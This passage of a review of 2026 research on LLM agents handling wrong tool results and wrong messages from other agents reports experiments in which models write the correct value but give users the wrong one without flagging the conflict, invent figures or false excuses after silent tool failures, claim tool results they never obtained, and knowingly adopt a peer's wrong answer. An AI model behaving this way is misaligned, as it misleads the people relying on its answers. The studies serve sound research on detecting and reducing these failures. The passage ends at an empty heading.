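Yang and colleagues read the final reasoning in runs where an agent had adopted a wrong calculation. Two Qwen reasoning models wrote out the correct value in 73% and 64% of these runs, then gave the user the wrong one. They mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs, but these figures include complaints about rounding and formatting, so they overstate how often the models recognised the error.

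Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained an error adopted from a tool also warned the user that the tool might be unreliable. Most of those warnings came from Muse, which included a warning in about half of its affected search answers. Without Muse, the figure is 1.5%.

A model told to use a calculator might report the calculator's figure out of obedience. That would explain why it gives the wrong number, but not why it doesn't mention the conflict. The approver in the textbook example could do something useful if told "the tool returned $2,170, but I get $2,604", but not if given only the $2,170 figure.

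### What each remedy costs when the tool is right

An agent that ignored its tools would never adopt their errors, so a remedy has to be judged on how the agent handles correct tool results as well as wrong ones. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The instructions were to compare tool results with what the model already knew, to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, or to disclose conflicts to the user.

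| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy when the tool is right | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption when it is wrong | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy when the tool is right | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption when it is wrong | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy when the tool is right | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
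| Code: adoption when it is wrong | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

Comparing lowered adoption most in search, but it also cost 3.3 points of accuracy when the results were right. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the tool is wrong. If a share q of searches returns false results, and every avoided adoption becomes a correct answer (a generous assumption), the gain equals the loss when

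7.8q = 3.3(1 − q), so q = 3.3 / 11.1 ≈ 30%

Few people would keep a search tool that was wrong 30% of the time. For an ordinary tool, the instruction to verify is the better choice, since it reduced adoption by 5.4 points without lowering accuracy. It might work even better in practice, because every further search in this test returned the same false answer.

Reliability labels had a smaller effect. With an instruction to consider the labels, marking false search results as "Low" reliability reduced their average adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, and marking them "High" left it at 74.9%. Naming a source, such as Reddit or Reuters, made about as little difference. The researchers labelled only false results, so the test doesn't show how a "Low" label affects true ones. A provider would also need a way to know which results deserve a "Low" label.

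Training open models to resist tool errors had disappointing results. The researchers tried several methods, including rewarding correct answers with both good and bad tools, and training the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that resists the error. The preference method made all three models it was tried on adopt fewer errors, but the largest drop was from 83.1% to 78.4%, and that model also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when tool results were correct. Training on successful examples, including examples of resisting a wrong tool, made two of the three models adopt more errors. These were modest training runs on mid-sized models, so a large developer might well do better.

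A classifier trained on three models' internal activity distinguished correct from altered calculations almost perfectly. Shifting that activity towards the pattern for altered calculations generally made the models less likely to adopt altered results, but the strongest shift made all three less accurate when the tool worked.

### Checking an answer and adopting it anyway

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) test agents with ToxicBench, a benchmark that gives an agent a small data table and a question about it. Software changes a tool's result before it reaches the agent but leaves the table unchanged, so the agent can still get the correct information.

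One question is which store had the highest revenue. The tool correctly finds Store B, with $450,000. The software then swaps the names, and the agent reads that Store A made $450,000. Asking whether $450,000 is a plausible amount won't help, because the amount is correct. The agent has to open the table and see which store it belongs to. Several things can happen next:

- The agent reports Store A straight away. It has adopted the error without checking.
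- It opens the table, finds the row for Store B and reports Store B. It has recovered.
- It runs the ranking again, gets Store A from a tool that is still faulty, and reports Store A. It has checked and still adopted the error.
- It remarks that the result "may need verification" and reports Store A. Tao and Yin don't count the remark as a check, because it produced no new evidence.

Counting only wrong answers would not distinguish the first run from the third, although the first agent needed to check and the third needed a better source to check against. Counting extra tool calls would distinguish them, but it would also be misleading because the third agent's extra call did not help.

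On 118 such tasks, altered results reduced a GPT model's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework that ran the agent. The drop was largest in smolagents, from 98% to 59%. The tables had at most 12 rows, so opening one to check would have taken little effort.

### Why a plain second attempt is the fair comparison

If an agent scores higher when it is run again with instructions to verify its first answer, the instructions may not be the reason. In ToxicBench's main test, the software alters only the first suitable result, so the tool usually works on the second attempt and the agent can get the right answer without suspecting an error.

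Tao and Yin therefore included a plain second attempt, which received the original question and no word about the first answer or about checking. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 118 tasks in four ways:

| Method | Correct after a one-off error | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second attempt, told to verify the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
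| The same, with a checklist of common errors | 97% | 40 seconds |

The checklist did clearly better than a single attempt but no better than a plain second attempt. The low score for simple verification may be partly a scoring error, since human graders marked it correct on all 20 tasks they reviewed, where the automatic scorer had given it 80%. Even so, simple verification did no better than the plain second attempt on those tasks.

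The smaller study *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) altered at most one tool result in each of 31 maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 100% to 81%. Both returned to 100% when the software made them reconsider every answer before submitting it. Each model raised one false alarm in 31 runs with a working tool, which did not reduce accuracy. But in 11 of the 55 runs with an altered result and a forced review, the agent repeated the same call and received the right value. The study had no plain second attempt as a control, so some of the recovery may be due to the fault having gone away.

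It also found that agents seldom used an optional checking tool. When they could call an independent reviewer, they did so in 7 of 54 runs with an altered result, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. They got all seven right, although they may have asked for help mainly when the error was easy to see.

One ToxicBench control tested the effect of a persistent fault by setting what evidence the agent saw on its second attempt. When that evidence was correct, 48 of 48 plain second attempts succeeded, as did 47 of 48 reviews of the first answer. When it was wrong again, both methods scored zero.

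Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which the software altered each suitable result with a probability of 25% to 100%. In 101 of them, the agent checked and then adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check had returned an altered result. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the automatic scorer found the right answer in only one of them. Most of these agents had used the same faulty tool again for their checks, rather than ignoring good evidence.

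### A tool that works but describes its result badly

All these errors are artificial. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found a similar problem in a working system, a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for 1920, though the search tool fetched at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". The search had worked as intended and the sentence was true, but an agent reading it could easily tell a user that the archive held 20 documents from 1920.

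Jeffries rewrote the tool's messages to include the missing facts and instructions for using them, and showed both versions to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Fact missing from the original message | Unsupported claims, original | Unsupported claims, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered only the first million characters | 100% | 8% |
| More documents matched than the tool listed | 62% | 0% |
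| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| An ID number belonged to a document, not a page scan | 100% | 94% |

In the last row, a harder case, the user wanted a scan number that was not in the output. The agents gave the document number instead, even when it was labeled as a document number.

A second model reading the same message did not catch false answers. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers of the first three kinds and asked three models whether the tool output supported them. The models accepted the answers in all 90 checks with the original messages and rejected them in all 90 with the rewritten ones. The checking models could reason about the problem, but the original messages didn't give them the facts they needed. The approver in the textbook purchase had the same problem when it saw only the buyer's total.

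Rewriting a message takes much less compute than training a model or running an agent twice, but it only works for omissions that somebody has found. It can't help when the tool's result is wrong.

### Visible failures and invented results

Open failures should be easier to handle, since the agent can at least detect that it lacks an answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this with 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, each with another way to reach the answer if the first failed. They introduced nine kinds of fault, from timeouts and locked databases to truncated results, and ran four agents 2,100 times in total.

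| Outcome of the run | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.6% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Wrong or invented result | 5.5% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Reported the failure or gave no result | 26.9% | 18.1% | 48.4% | 55.2% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but gave a false result more than three times as often. The difference in false results may matter more to someone relying on the answer than the five-point difference in accuracy, because they can ask an agent to try again if it reports that it failed.

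The kind of fault had a larger effect than the choice of model. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents gave a false result in 15% of runs and reported failure in 78%. When the tool returned only part of the data, they gave a false result in 38% of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows and added those up.

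The agent correctly added up the rows it received but didn't notice that the data was incomplete. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, although the agent invented nothing. Truncated results account for about a third of all the false answers in the study, so the range of 6% to 26% combines undetected tool errors with invented answers. To separate the two, the researchers changed only what the faulty tool returned. Partial data led to false results in 35% of runs. Agents also sometimes made up results when they had no data, in 20% of runs after an empty but valid reply and in 16% after an explicit refusal.

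Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast between failures marked as errors and failures marked "ok". They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made sure that the tool never supplied them. In the main test, the model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool's reply was marked as an error. When the reply was marked "ok" but the value was missing, garbled or out of date, dishonest answers became common, reaching 45% when the balance read "[REDACTED]". Dishonest answers included invented figures and false excuses, such as claiming not to have access to account balances. The model seems to have relied heavily on the status field.

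Agents can report a tool's result without having called the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested models mostly from 2024 and 2025 and found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. A different framework would have prevented many of these cases. The one used in the tests accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text, then ended the run before the tool could start.

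Gurram also measured the effect of giving a correct tool the wrong input. After a model wrote its first tool call, software changed one argument, for example from London to Manchester in a weather request. Over 1,085 paired runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The starting figure was high partly because the prompt left out the names of the tools' inputs. Where the changed call ran without errors, the rise was 44.7 points. A panel of language models grading the same pairs found a rise of only 2.5 points, because its answer key held descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" instead of the right temperatures.

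### Getting agents to admit failure

Telling an agent to be honest helps when it knows that something has failed. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. False results fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, and correct ones barely changed (45.6% to 44.9%). With truncated data, false results did not fall (38% to 40%), because an agent that mistakes part of a table for the whole table doesn't know that any data is missing.

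Sethi and colleagues added a more specific one-sentence instruction requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering, and dishonest answers dropped from 14.1% to 0.9%. Every tool in that comparison had failed, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model might write "FAILED" after a good result.

The most effective remedy in Kaynar and colleagues' study was a second, stronger model, backed by ordinary code. The model watched for repeated errors and suggested other approaches. The code checked whether the main figures in the final answer appeared in any tool output and, for simple totals and averages, repeated the calculation. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. Correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and false ones fell to 10.8%. Truncated data was again the hardest case. False results there fell only from 38% to 32%, because $32,000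 is the correct sum of the rows that the tool returned.

### Measuring reliability over repeated runs

A company that runs an agent thousands of times needs to know how consistently it succeeds. *ReliabilityBench* measures this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will succeed eight times in a row on only about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth will do so on 90%. The second agent is much easier to work with because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

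The benchmark's second measure is the fault rate (λ), which sets how often tool calls go wrong. At its medium setting, 17.5% of calls receive a fault, such as a timeout, a rate limit (a temporary refusal because of too many requests) or a partial response. The chance of meeting at least one fault rises from 32% with two calls to 62% with five. Two agents tested at the same λ can therefore face very different numbers of faults if one makes more calls.

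*ReliabilityBench* also varies the wording of the request and reports the success rate for each combination of wording and faults. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with plain wording and no faults, and 84.0% of the time with both reworded requests and faults.

The framework is more useful than the results. The experiments covered two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with only two runs per task, too few to say much about consistency. The benchmark's author calls rate limits the most damaging fault and timeouts the least. But out of 80 runs for each fault, 75 succeeded with rate limits (93.75%) and 79 with timeouts (98.75%), and a difference of four runs could easily be chance.

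How long a fault lasts matters as much as how often it occurs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* used a harsher mix of mostly permanent faults, and average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Retrying doesn't help when a tool is permanently unavailable, however capable the model is. The larger of the paper's two open models, with 120 billion parameters, kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the one with 20 billion.

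### Advice about recovery, and the newest models

Developers often advise agents on what to do after a failure. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared such advice with a neutral message that only offered one more turn, the same kind of control as ToxicBench's plain second attempt. The agents had to file a report and open an issue in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, while some of their requests failed.

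The advice made GPT-4o mini worse by 8.3 percentage points and had no clear effect on GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1. In all 20 runs that GPT-4o mini lost, it met a rate limit of one or five seconds, then made no further calls and reported that the task was incomplete, although it still had its tools. It may have done this because the advice ended by telling it to do so if a step remained blocked, but another part of the message could be responsible.

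GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model named in any of these tool experiments, also did worse with advice. Its results were worse in 17 of 215 paired comparisons and better in none, and all 17 worse results came during a burst of server errors. Gupta later tried a revised version of the advice that also told the agent which of its actions had gone through. GPT-4o mini's correct outcomes rose from 72 to 82 out of 96. Sol and a Claude model did not improve, because they already completed every recoverable task the study observed.

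That suggests that newer models cope well with temporary, visible faults, at least on short tasks where the prompt spells out what to write. It doesn't show how they handle silent errors. The most recent models in those tests are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 in Jeffries's archive experiment, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 in Yang and colleagues' search test.

### Ignoring a tool that is right

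An agent can also make the opposite mistake and trust itself over a correct tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that needed a tool, in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and 250 that didn't. For the questions that needed one, the tool always returned a value different from the one a model was likely to remember, and the test counted the tool's value as correct.

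| Model | Used the tool correctly | Did not call it | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

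Grok 4.3 had the best score of the 19 models. In most failures, the model never made a valid tool call. When a tool did return a result, nearly all the models used it. The exceptions were the two Llama models, which called tools for almost everything, including questions that needed none, and ignored the results more often than any other model.

To the agent, these questions look much like Yang and colleagues' altered searches, because in both a tool returns a normal-looking value that conflicts with memory. The agent should follow the tool in Soni's test but not in Yang and colleagues', so an agent that always followed its tools would never ignore a result in the first and would adopt every error in the second. GPT-5.4 mini, which was tested in both, ignored a correct result on 5.5% of Soni's questions. In Yang and colleagues' test, false search results overrode 66% of the correct answers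 it could give from memory. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but together the figures suggest a habit of following tools more than an ability to tell good results from bad ones.

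## Experiments on one agent reading another agent's wrong answer

The approver in the textbook purchase and the agents that relied on a sub-agent's summaries couldn't see the original sources. Gong and colleagues studied handoffs in which the receiving agent had the evidence, and measured how often a wrong message overturned an answer the agent would otherwise have got right.

### The two-agent handoff

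One model, the sender, drafts an answer with its reasoning. A second model, the receiver, reads the question, the draft and the evidence, then gives the final answer. In most tests the sender was GPT-4o mini, and its errors were its own rather than planted.

Five receivers worked on five benchmarks. The task in BIRD is to write a database query, and the evidence is a description of the database. Answering the questions in HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA requires combining facts from several passages, and DROP tests reading comprehension. The sender was wrong on 13% of the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA and 61% of those in BIRD.

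Each question came in four versions, with the evidence present or absent and the message shown or hidden. To hide a message, the researchers replaced the draft with a placeholder such as "N/A" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. As before, the message's value is the change it makes to the receiver's accuracy.

For example, GPT-4o mini answered 58 of the 150 BIRD questions correctly with the evidence alone. When it also saw the draft, it lost 12 of those answers and gained 14 others, for a total of 60:

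value = 60/150 − 58/150 = 40.0% − 38.7% = +1.3 points

The total is small even though 26 results changed. When the receiver didn't have the database description, the draft raised its score by about 27 points, because the receiver could answer almost nothing by itself.

### Help and harm

The table shows some of the results with evidence present. A receiver counts as "right alone" if it answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the message.

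| Receiver and benchmark | Right alone | Of these, overturned | Wrong alone | Of these, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, BIRD | 58 | 12 | 92 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6, BIRD | 75 | 24 | 75 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini, 2WikiMultihopQA | 67 | 1 | 53 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, HotpotQA | 172 | 18 | 28 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-plus, HotpotQA | 180 | 15 | 20 | 0 |

Across the 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark, messages overturned 297 of the 2,667 answers that receivers got right alone (11.1%). The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi on BIRD. On the four benchmarks other than DROP, messages also corrected 202 of the 966 answers that receivers got wrong alone (21%). Help and harm nearly cancelled out, with an average value of −0.6 points (95% interval −4.1 to +3.3).

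Part of the harm comes from strong models reading a weak model's drafts. When GPT-5.4 instead sent messages to the weaker GPT-4o mini, the messages raised scores by 2.3 points on HotpotQA and 29.3 on LBMusique.

The 11.1% figure greatly understates how often a wrong draft overturns a correct answer, though, because many of the 2,667 answers came with a correct draft, which gave the receiver no error to adopt. On BIRD, GPT-4o mini could answer on its own 17 of the 92 questions that the sender got wrong, but it got 11 of those 17 (65%) wrong after reading the sender's draft. In a separate HotpotQA test, wrong drafts overturned 17 of 64 correct answers (27%).

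### Taking over the sender's answer

Gong and colleagues checked 82 overturned answers, where a receiver that would have been right without the sender's message was wrong after reading it. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the sender. Gong and colleagues call this pattern answer substitution, and they estimate that chance would produce a match about 20% of the time.

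Some of the answers counted as wrong are debatable. One question asks for the larger area whose most populated island contains a certain church. The island is Tenerife, and the expected answer is Macaronesia, a region of several Atlantic island groups. Kimi followed the sender and answered "Canary Islands", which also fits the passages it was given. Such cases would inflate the count of overturned answers, though nobody has measured by how much.

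### What the controls rule out

Another model rewrote each message to reach the opposite conclusion in the same step-by-step format, so wrong conclusions became right and vice versa. This tested whether any extra text would have distracted the receivers.

| Accuracy | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, sender wrong | 57% | 37% | 67% |
| HotpotQA, sender right | 91% | 96% | 57% |
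| LBMusique, sender wrong | 11% | 8% | 50% |
| LBMusique, sender right | 68% | 90% | 51% |

The receiver's accuracy depended on the message's conclusion, which distraction alone cannot explain. But the rewriting also changed some of the reasoning. A stricter version took correct messages and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. On LBMusique this overturned 12 of GPT-4o mini's 48 answers and 13 of DeepSeek's 51, but only 3 of Kimi's 49. On BIRD it overturned one answer out of 113 across the three receivers. A wrong final answer can therefore outweigh sound reasoning, as it did in Garcia's experiments, but here it usually didn't.

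The reasons in a message can matter more than its verdict, at least on questions of opinion. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had models judge whether Taiwanese politicians should be recalled from office. The first model read ten slanted comments and passed on its judgment. On a scale from −1 to +1, later models' judgments shifted by 0.097 when they received the verdict and the reasons, 0.067 with the reasons alone, and 0.021 with only the verdict and a confidence score. When the verdict conflicted with what a receiver had concluded from its own evidence, the receiver moved about a quarter of the way back on average. Receivers repeated the sender's verdict 76% of the time when both used the same model and 53% when they used different ones, although two copies of a model may agree more often to begin with.

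Gong and colleagues next tested whether receivers were deferring to a fellow agent. They showed the receivers the same wrong messages with different labels, using HotpotQA questions that each receiver could answer alone.

| Answers overturned | GPT-4o mini (of 64) | DeepSeek V3.2 (of 64) | Kimi K2.6 (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Teammate" | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| "Unverified tool" | 16 | 8 | 3 |
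| No label | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| "Teammate", and told that evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

None of the differences among the labelled and unlabelled messages was statistically significant, so deference to a teammate does not explain the harm. Small effects could have gone undetected, especially for Kimi, which changed so few answers. Labels can matter when they mark a peer as a member of the model's own group or another group, which a label such as "tool" does not do. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer shared by seven peers. The models adopted it 16.7% of the time when the peers belonged to their own group, 7.6% when they belonged to another, and 13.3% when there were no groups.

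Receivers might also adopt a message's answer because they read it before forming a view. In another control, the researchers recorded the receiver's answer from the evidence alone before showing it the message. Correct messages still helped and wrong ones still did damage, so a message doesn't have to come first to influence the receiver. This control also addresses a concern about the HotpotQA prompt, which told receivers to revise "your answer" or repeat their original one. Receivers in the basic test had no earlier answer, so they might have taken the sender's answer for their own.

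Finally, a second look might change some right answers to wrong ones even without a message. The researchers controlled for this by giving both versions the same two-step review, with a placeholder replacing the message in one. On HotpotQA questions that the sender got wrong, GPT-4o mini was right only without the message in 34 cases and right only with it in 5. The counts were 9 and 0 for DeepSeek, and 4 and 0 for Kimi, which is too few to settle the matter for Kimi. Both versions had the same number of attempts, so the second attempt can't account for the difference.

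### Reasoning step by step

Asking receivers to work through their evidence helped only sometimes, although it should help if they neglect it. On HotpotQA, step-by-step reasoning made no statistically significant difference to how often the sender's mistakes overturned correct answers in any of four models, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 15% to 32%. On LBMusique, Kimi's rate fell from 14 of 15 correct answers to 10 of 18, but the sender's mistakes overturned all nine of GPT-4o mini's correct answers with or without step-by-step reasoning.

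Reasoning worked far better against errors the researchers had planted. On HotpotQA, it cut DeepSeek's rate from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. A tester who used only planted errors could easily conclude that reasoning solves the problem.

In about 80% of their overturned answers, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 wrote no real reasoning, although the defence instructed them to. In theirs, DeepSeek and Kimi nearly always cited relevant evidence but still followed the sender. For example, when asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, was from the US, DeepSeek noted that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and remarked that the sender "oddly picks Wayne Wang". It then gave Wang as its own answer "for consistency".

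In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) partly explain when reasoning helps. They told 23 open models what other models had supposedly answered. One wrong answer attributed to another model reversed 11% of correct answers on MMLU. They then tested defences against conforming to a unanimous group, counting how often a model kept a right answer when the group was wrong and how often it corrected a wrong answer when the group was right.

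In subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, reasoning raised the first rate by 7.2 points and the second by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither rate much. Prompts without a reasoning step mostly made models less likely to change their answers. With Reflection, the strongest of these prompts on MMLU, models kept 7.9 points more of their right answers but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections.

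The receivers in Gong and colleagues' study had the evidence, so in principle they could work out the answers themselves. But a model that reads a sender's argument while it reasons may not be reasoning independently, as the example of the two directors suggests.

### When a filter pays

Another remedy is to have a separate model check each message and remove those that look wrong. Gong and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that wrong messages could be identified perfectly. Removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points on BIRD, 6.7 on LBMusique and 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Removing a correct message lowered accuracy by 20.7 points on BIRD and 25.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

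A real detector flags some messages of each kind. Its precision, p, is the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. On BIRD, the filter breaks even when

10.9p = 20.7(1 − p), so p = 20.7 / (20.7 + 10.9) ≈ 66%

On 2WikiMultihopQA the same calculation gives 25.4 / (25.4 + 1.7), or about 94%. These thresholds are rough because the calculation treats flagged messages as typical. If a detector flags mainly blatant errors that the receiver would have ignored anyway, the filter needs to be even more precise.

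The researchers also tried an actual detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each message alongside the receiver's evidence:

| | BIRD | LBMusique | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Share of wrong messages caught | 61% | 43% | 44% |
| Accuracy without the filter | 40.0% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with flagged messages removed | 46.0% | 55.3% | 73.0% |

The filter helped on BIRD, where its precision was well above the break-even point, and hurt slightly on 2WikiMultihopQA, where its precision was far below that point. The confidence intervals are wide, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The detector had few mistakes to catch on 2WikiMultihopQA, because the sender made only 16 in 120 answers. It caught seven of them and raised 13 false alarms. At the average gains and losses above, even one false alarm would have outweighed the benefit of all seven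 catches.

Giving the flagged questions to a model from another family, without the message, worked better than only removing the message. Accuracy reached 49.3% on BIRD, 61.4% on LBMusique and 76.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Much of the advantage on LBMusique probably came from using stronger models.

Telling the receiver exactly where a message contradicted the evidence also helped, more than a general warning did. But this test again relied on perfect knowledge of the errors. A warning that pointed to the wrong place did not help.

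Even a filter that detected wrong answers perfectly would remove some useful messages. When Kimi was the sender on LBMusique, its wrong messages raised accuracy by 19.1 points on questions the receiver couldn't answer alone, often because the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a message about rolling metal that gave a formula for the correct answer, 7.00 mm, but then answered 1.73 mm. A model that read this message with four other wrong proposals solved the problem in 13 of 40 attempts, and in none of 20 without it. The researchers also retested 73 wrong messages that had seemed to help Gemma, an open model, and 34 passed the retest, more than they expected from chance. The evidence for a second model was weak, and they found no practical way to identify useful wrong messages in advance.

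Checking also costs money, so an agent has to decide when a message is worth checking. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this decision in 324 simulated collaborations, where the agent was told the costs and the rules for its partner's behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the collaborations. In 32 cases where testing the partner cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Gong and colleagues' receivers had a harder task, because nobody told them how often the sender was wrong.

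## Experiments on errors and cheating in larger groups of agents

In a group of three or more agents, a wrong message may reach several agents at once, while a correct one reaches them by another route. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared six common ways to connect agents:

- **Sequence:** each agent passes its work to the next, as the buyer does to the approver.
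- **Vote:** the agents answer separately, and the majority answer wins.
- **Debate:** the agents read one another's answers and argue before settling on one.
- **Hierarchy:** a lead agent hands out the work and combines the results.
- **Feedback loop:** one agent drafts, another criticises, and the first revises, for a fixed number of rounds.
- **Mesh:** the agents exchange messages directly with one another.

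### An error that every agent reads

Yu and colleagues ran these structures on HotpotQA questions with three Qwen models of 9 to 122 billion parameters. Another model planted errors in the text, for example by changing a name or a date. The altered version went to all the agents that read the shared material in one condition, and to only one of them in the other.

Averaged over the six structures, an error in the shared material cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same error given to one agent cut it by only about 2 to 4 points.

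When only one agent has the altered text, the others can compare its message with a correct copy. When they all have it, a second opinion adds little, and a majority vote can't correct a false page that every voter believes. The school's approver never sees the shop's page, so the small loss in the one-agent condition wouldn't apply to it. A tester who plants errors in only one agent's input could miss most of the danger from a bad shared document.

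The structure that was most accurate on clean material was not always the least affected by errors. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the mesh fell from 38% accuracy to 8% when every agent read the error, while the feedback loop fell from 34% to 28%. The largest model lost 21 to 33 percentage points, but it also had more correct answers to lose, since it was the most accurate on clean material in every structure.

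### Predicting how far an error will spread

Testing every error in every structure is expensive, so Yu and colleagues built a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) to predict the outcome from measurements of single agents. It works in three steps:

1. Run the same question with and without the error. A scoring model compares what each agent read and wrote in the two runs, and rates the differences from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and irrelevance.
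2. For each agent, estimate how strongly a change in the source material or in an earlier agent's message alters its input, and how strongly a change in its input alters its output.
3. Start with the planted error and work through the agents in order, using each predicted output to predict the next input. Each round of feedback counts as a new step, so the calculation never goes in circles.

Suppose the buyer and the approver both read one document. (The numbers are invented.) The buyer's message changes by 0.8 for every 1.0 of change in what it reads. That message and the document each contribute half of the approver's input, and the approver passes on 0.9 of any change. The predicted change in the final decision is then

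error in the buyer's copy only: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

error in both copies: 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.81

An error in both copies reaches the decision by two routes, and the model adds them up. For a group of any size, the formula is

predicted change = C (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) M B z

Here z is the size of the original error, B describes how it enters the agents' inputs, and M describes how each agent turns a changed input into a changed output. W describes how a change in one agent's output affects the next agent's output, so W² covers routes with two handoffs. L is the number of handoffs on the longest route, and C selects the final answer. In this model an agent can weaken an error, but a good message can't cancel out a bad one because none of the estimated factors can be negative.

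The main test was whether REPA could rank conditions by how much the final output changed. Yu and colleagues compared REPA with direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original error without modelling the agents in between. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking is perfect.

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, REPA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
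| Rank correlation, direct regression | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Average error, REPA | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Average error, direct regression | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

REPA averaged 0.84 against 0.47 for direct regression, but its estimates of the size of each change were only slightly better. The comparison also favoured REPA, because the regression used the same equation whether an error went to one agent or to all of them. This difference had a large effect on accuracy, so much of REPA's advantage may come from accounting for where the error entered. A regression fitted separately to each condition would have been a stronger baseline.

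Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions from ten sources. Seven sources each cover one topic, from the Roman Empire to blockchain, and three are existing question sets that require combining several facts. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 across the ten but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. REPA could rank well and still estimate poorly, as on photosynthesis, where the correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39 on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1.

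There are other reasons for caution. All three models belong to the Qwen family. The scoring wasn't fully blind, because the scoring model's prompt included information about the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. The scores measure how much an output changed, and a large change can still leave the answer correct.

### Finding the faulty agent

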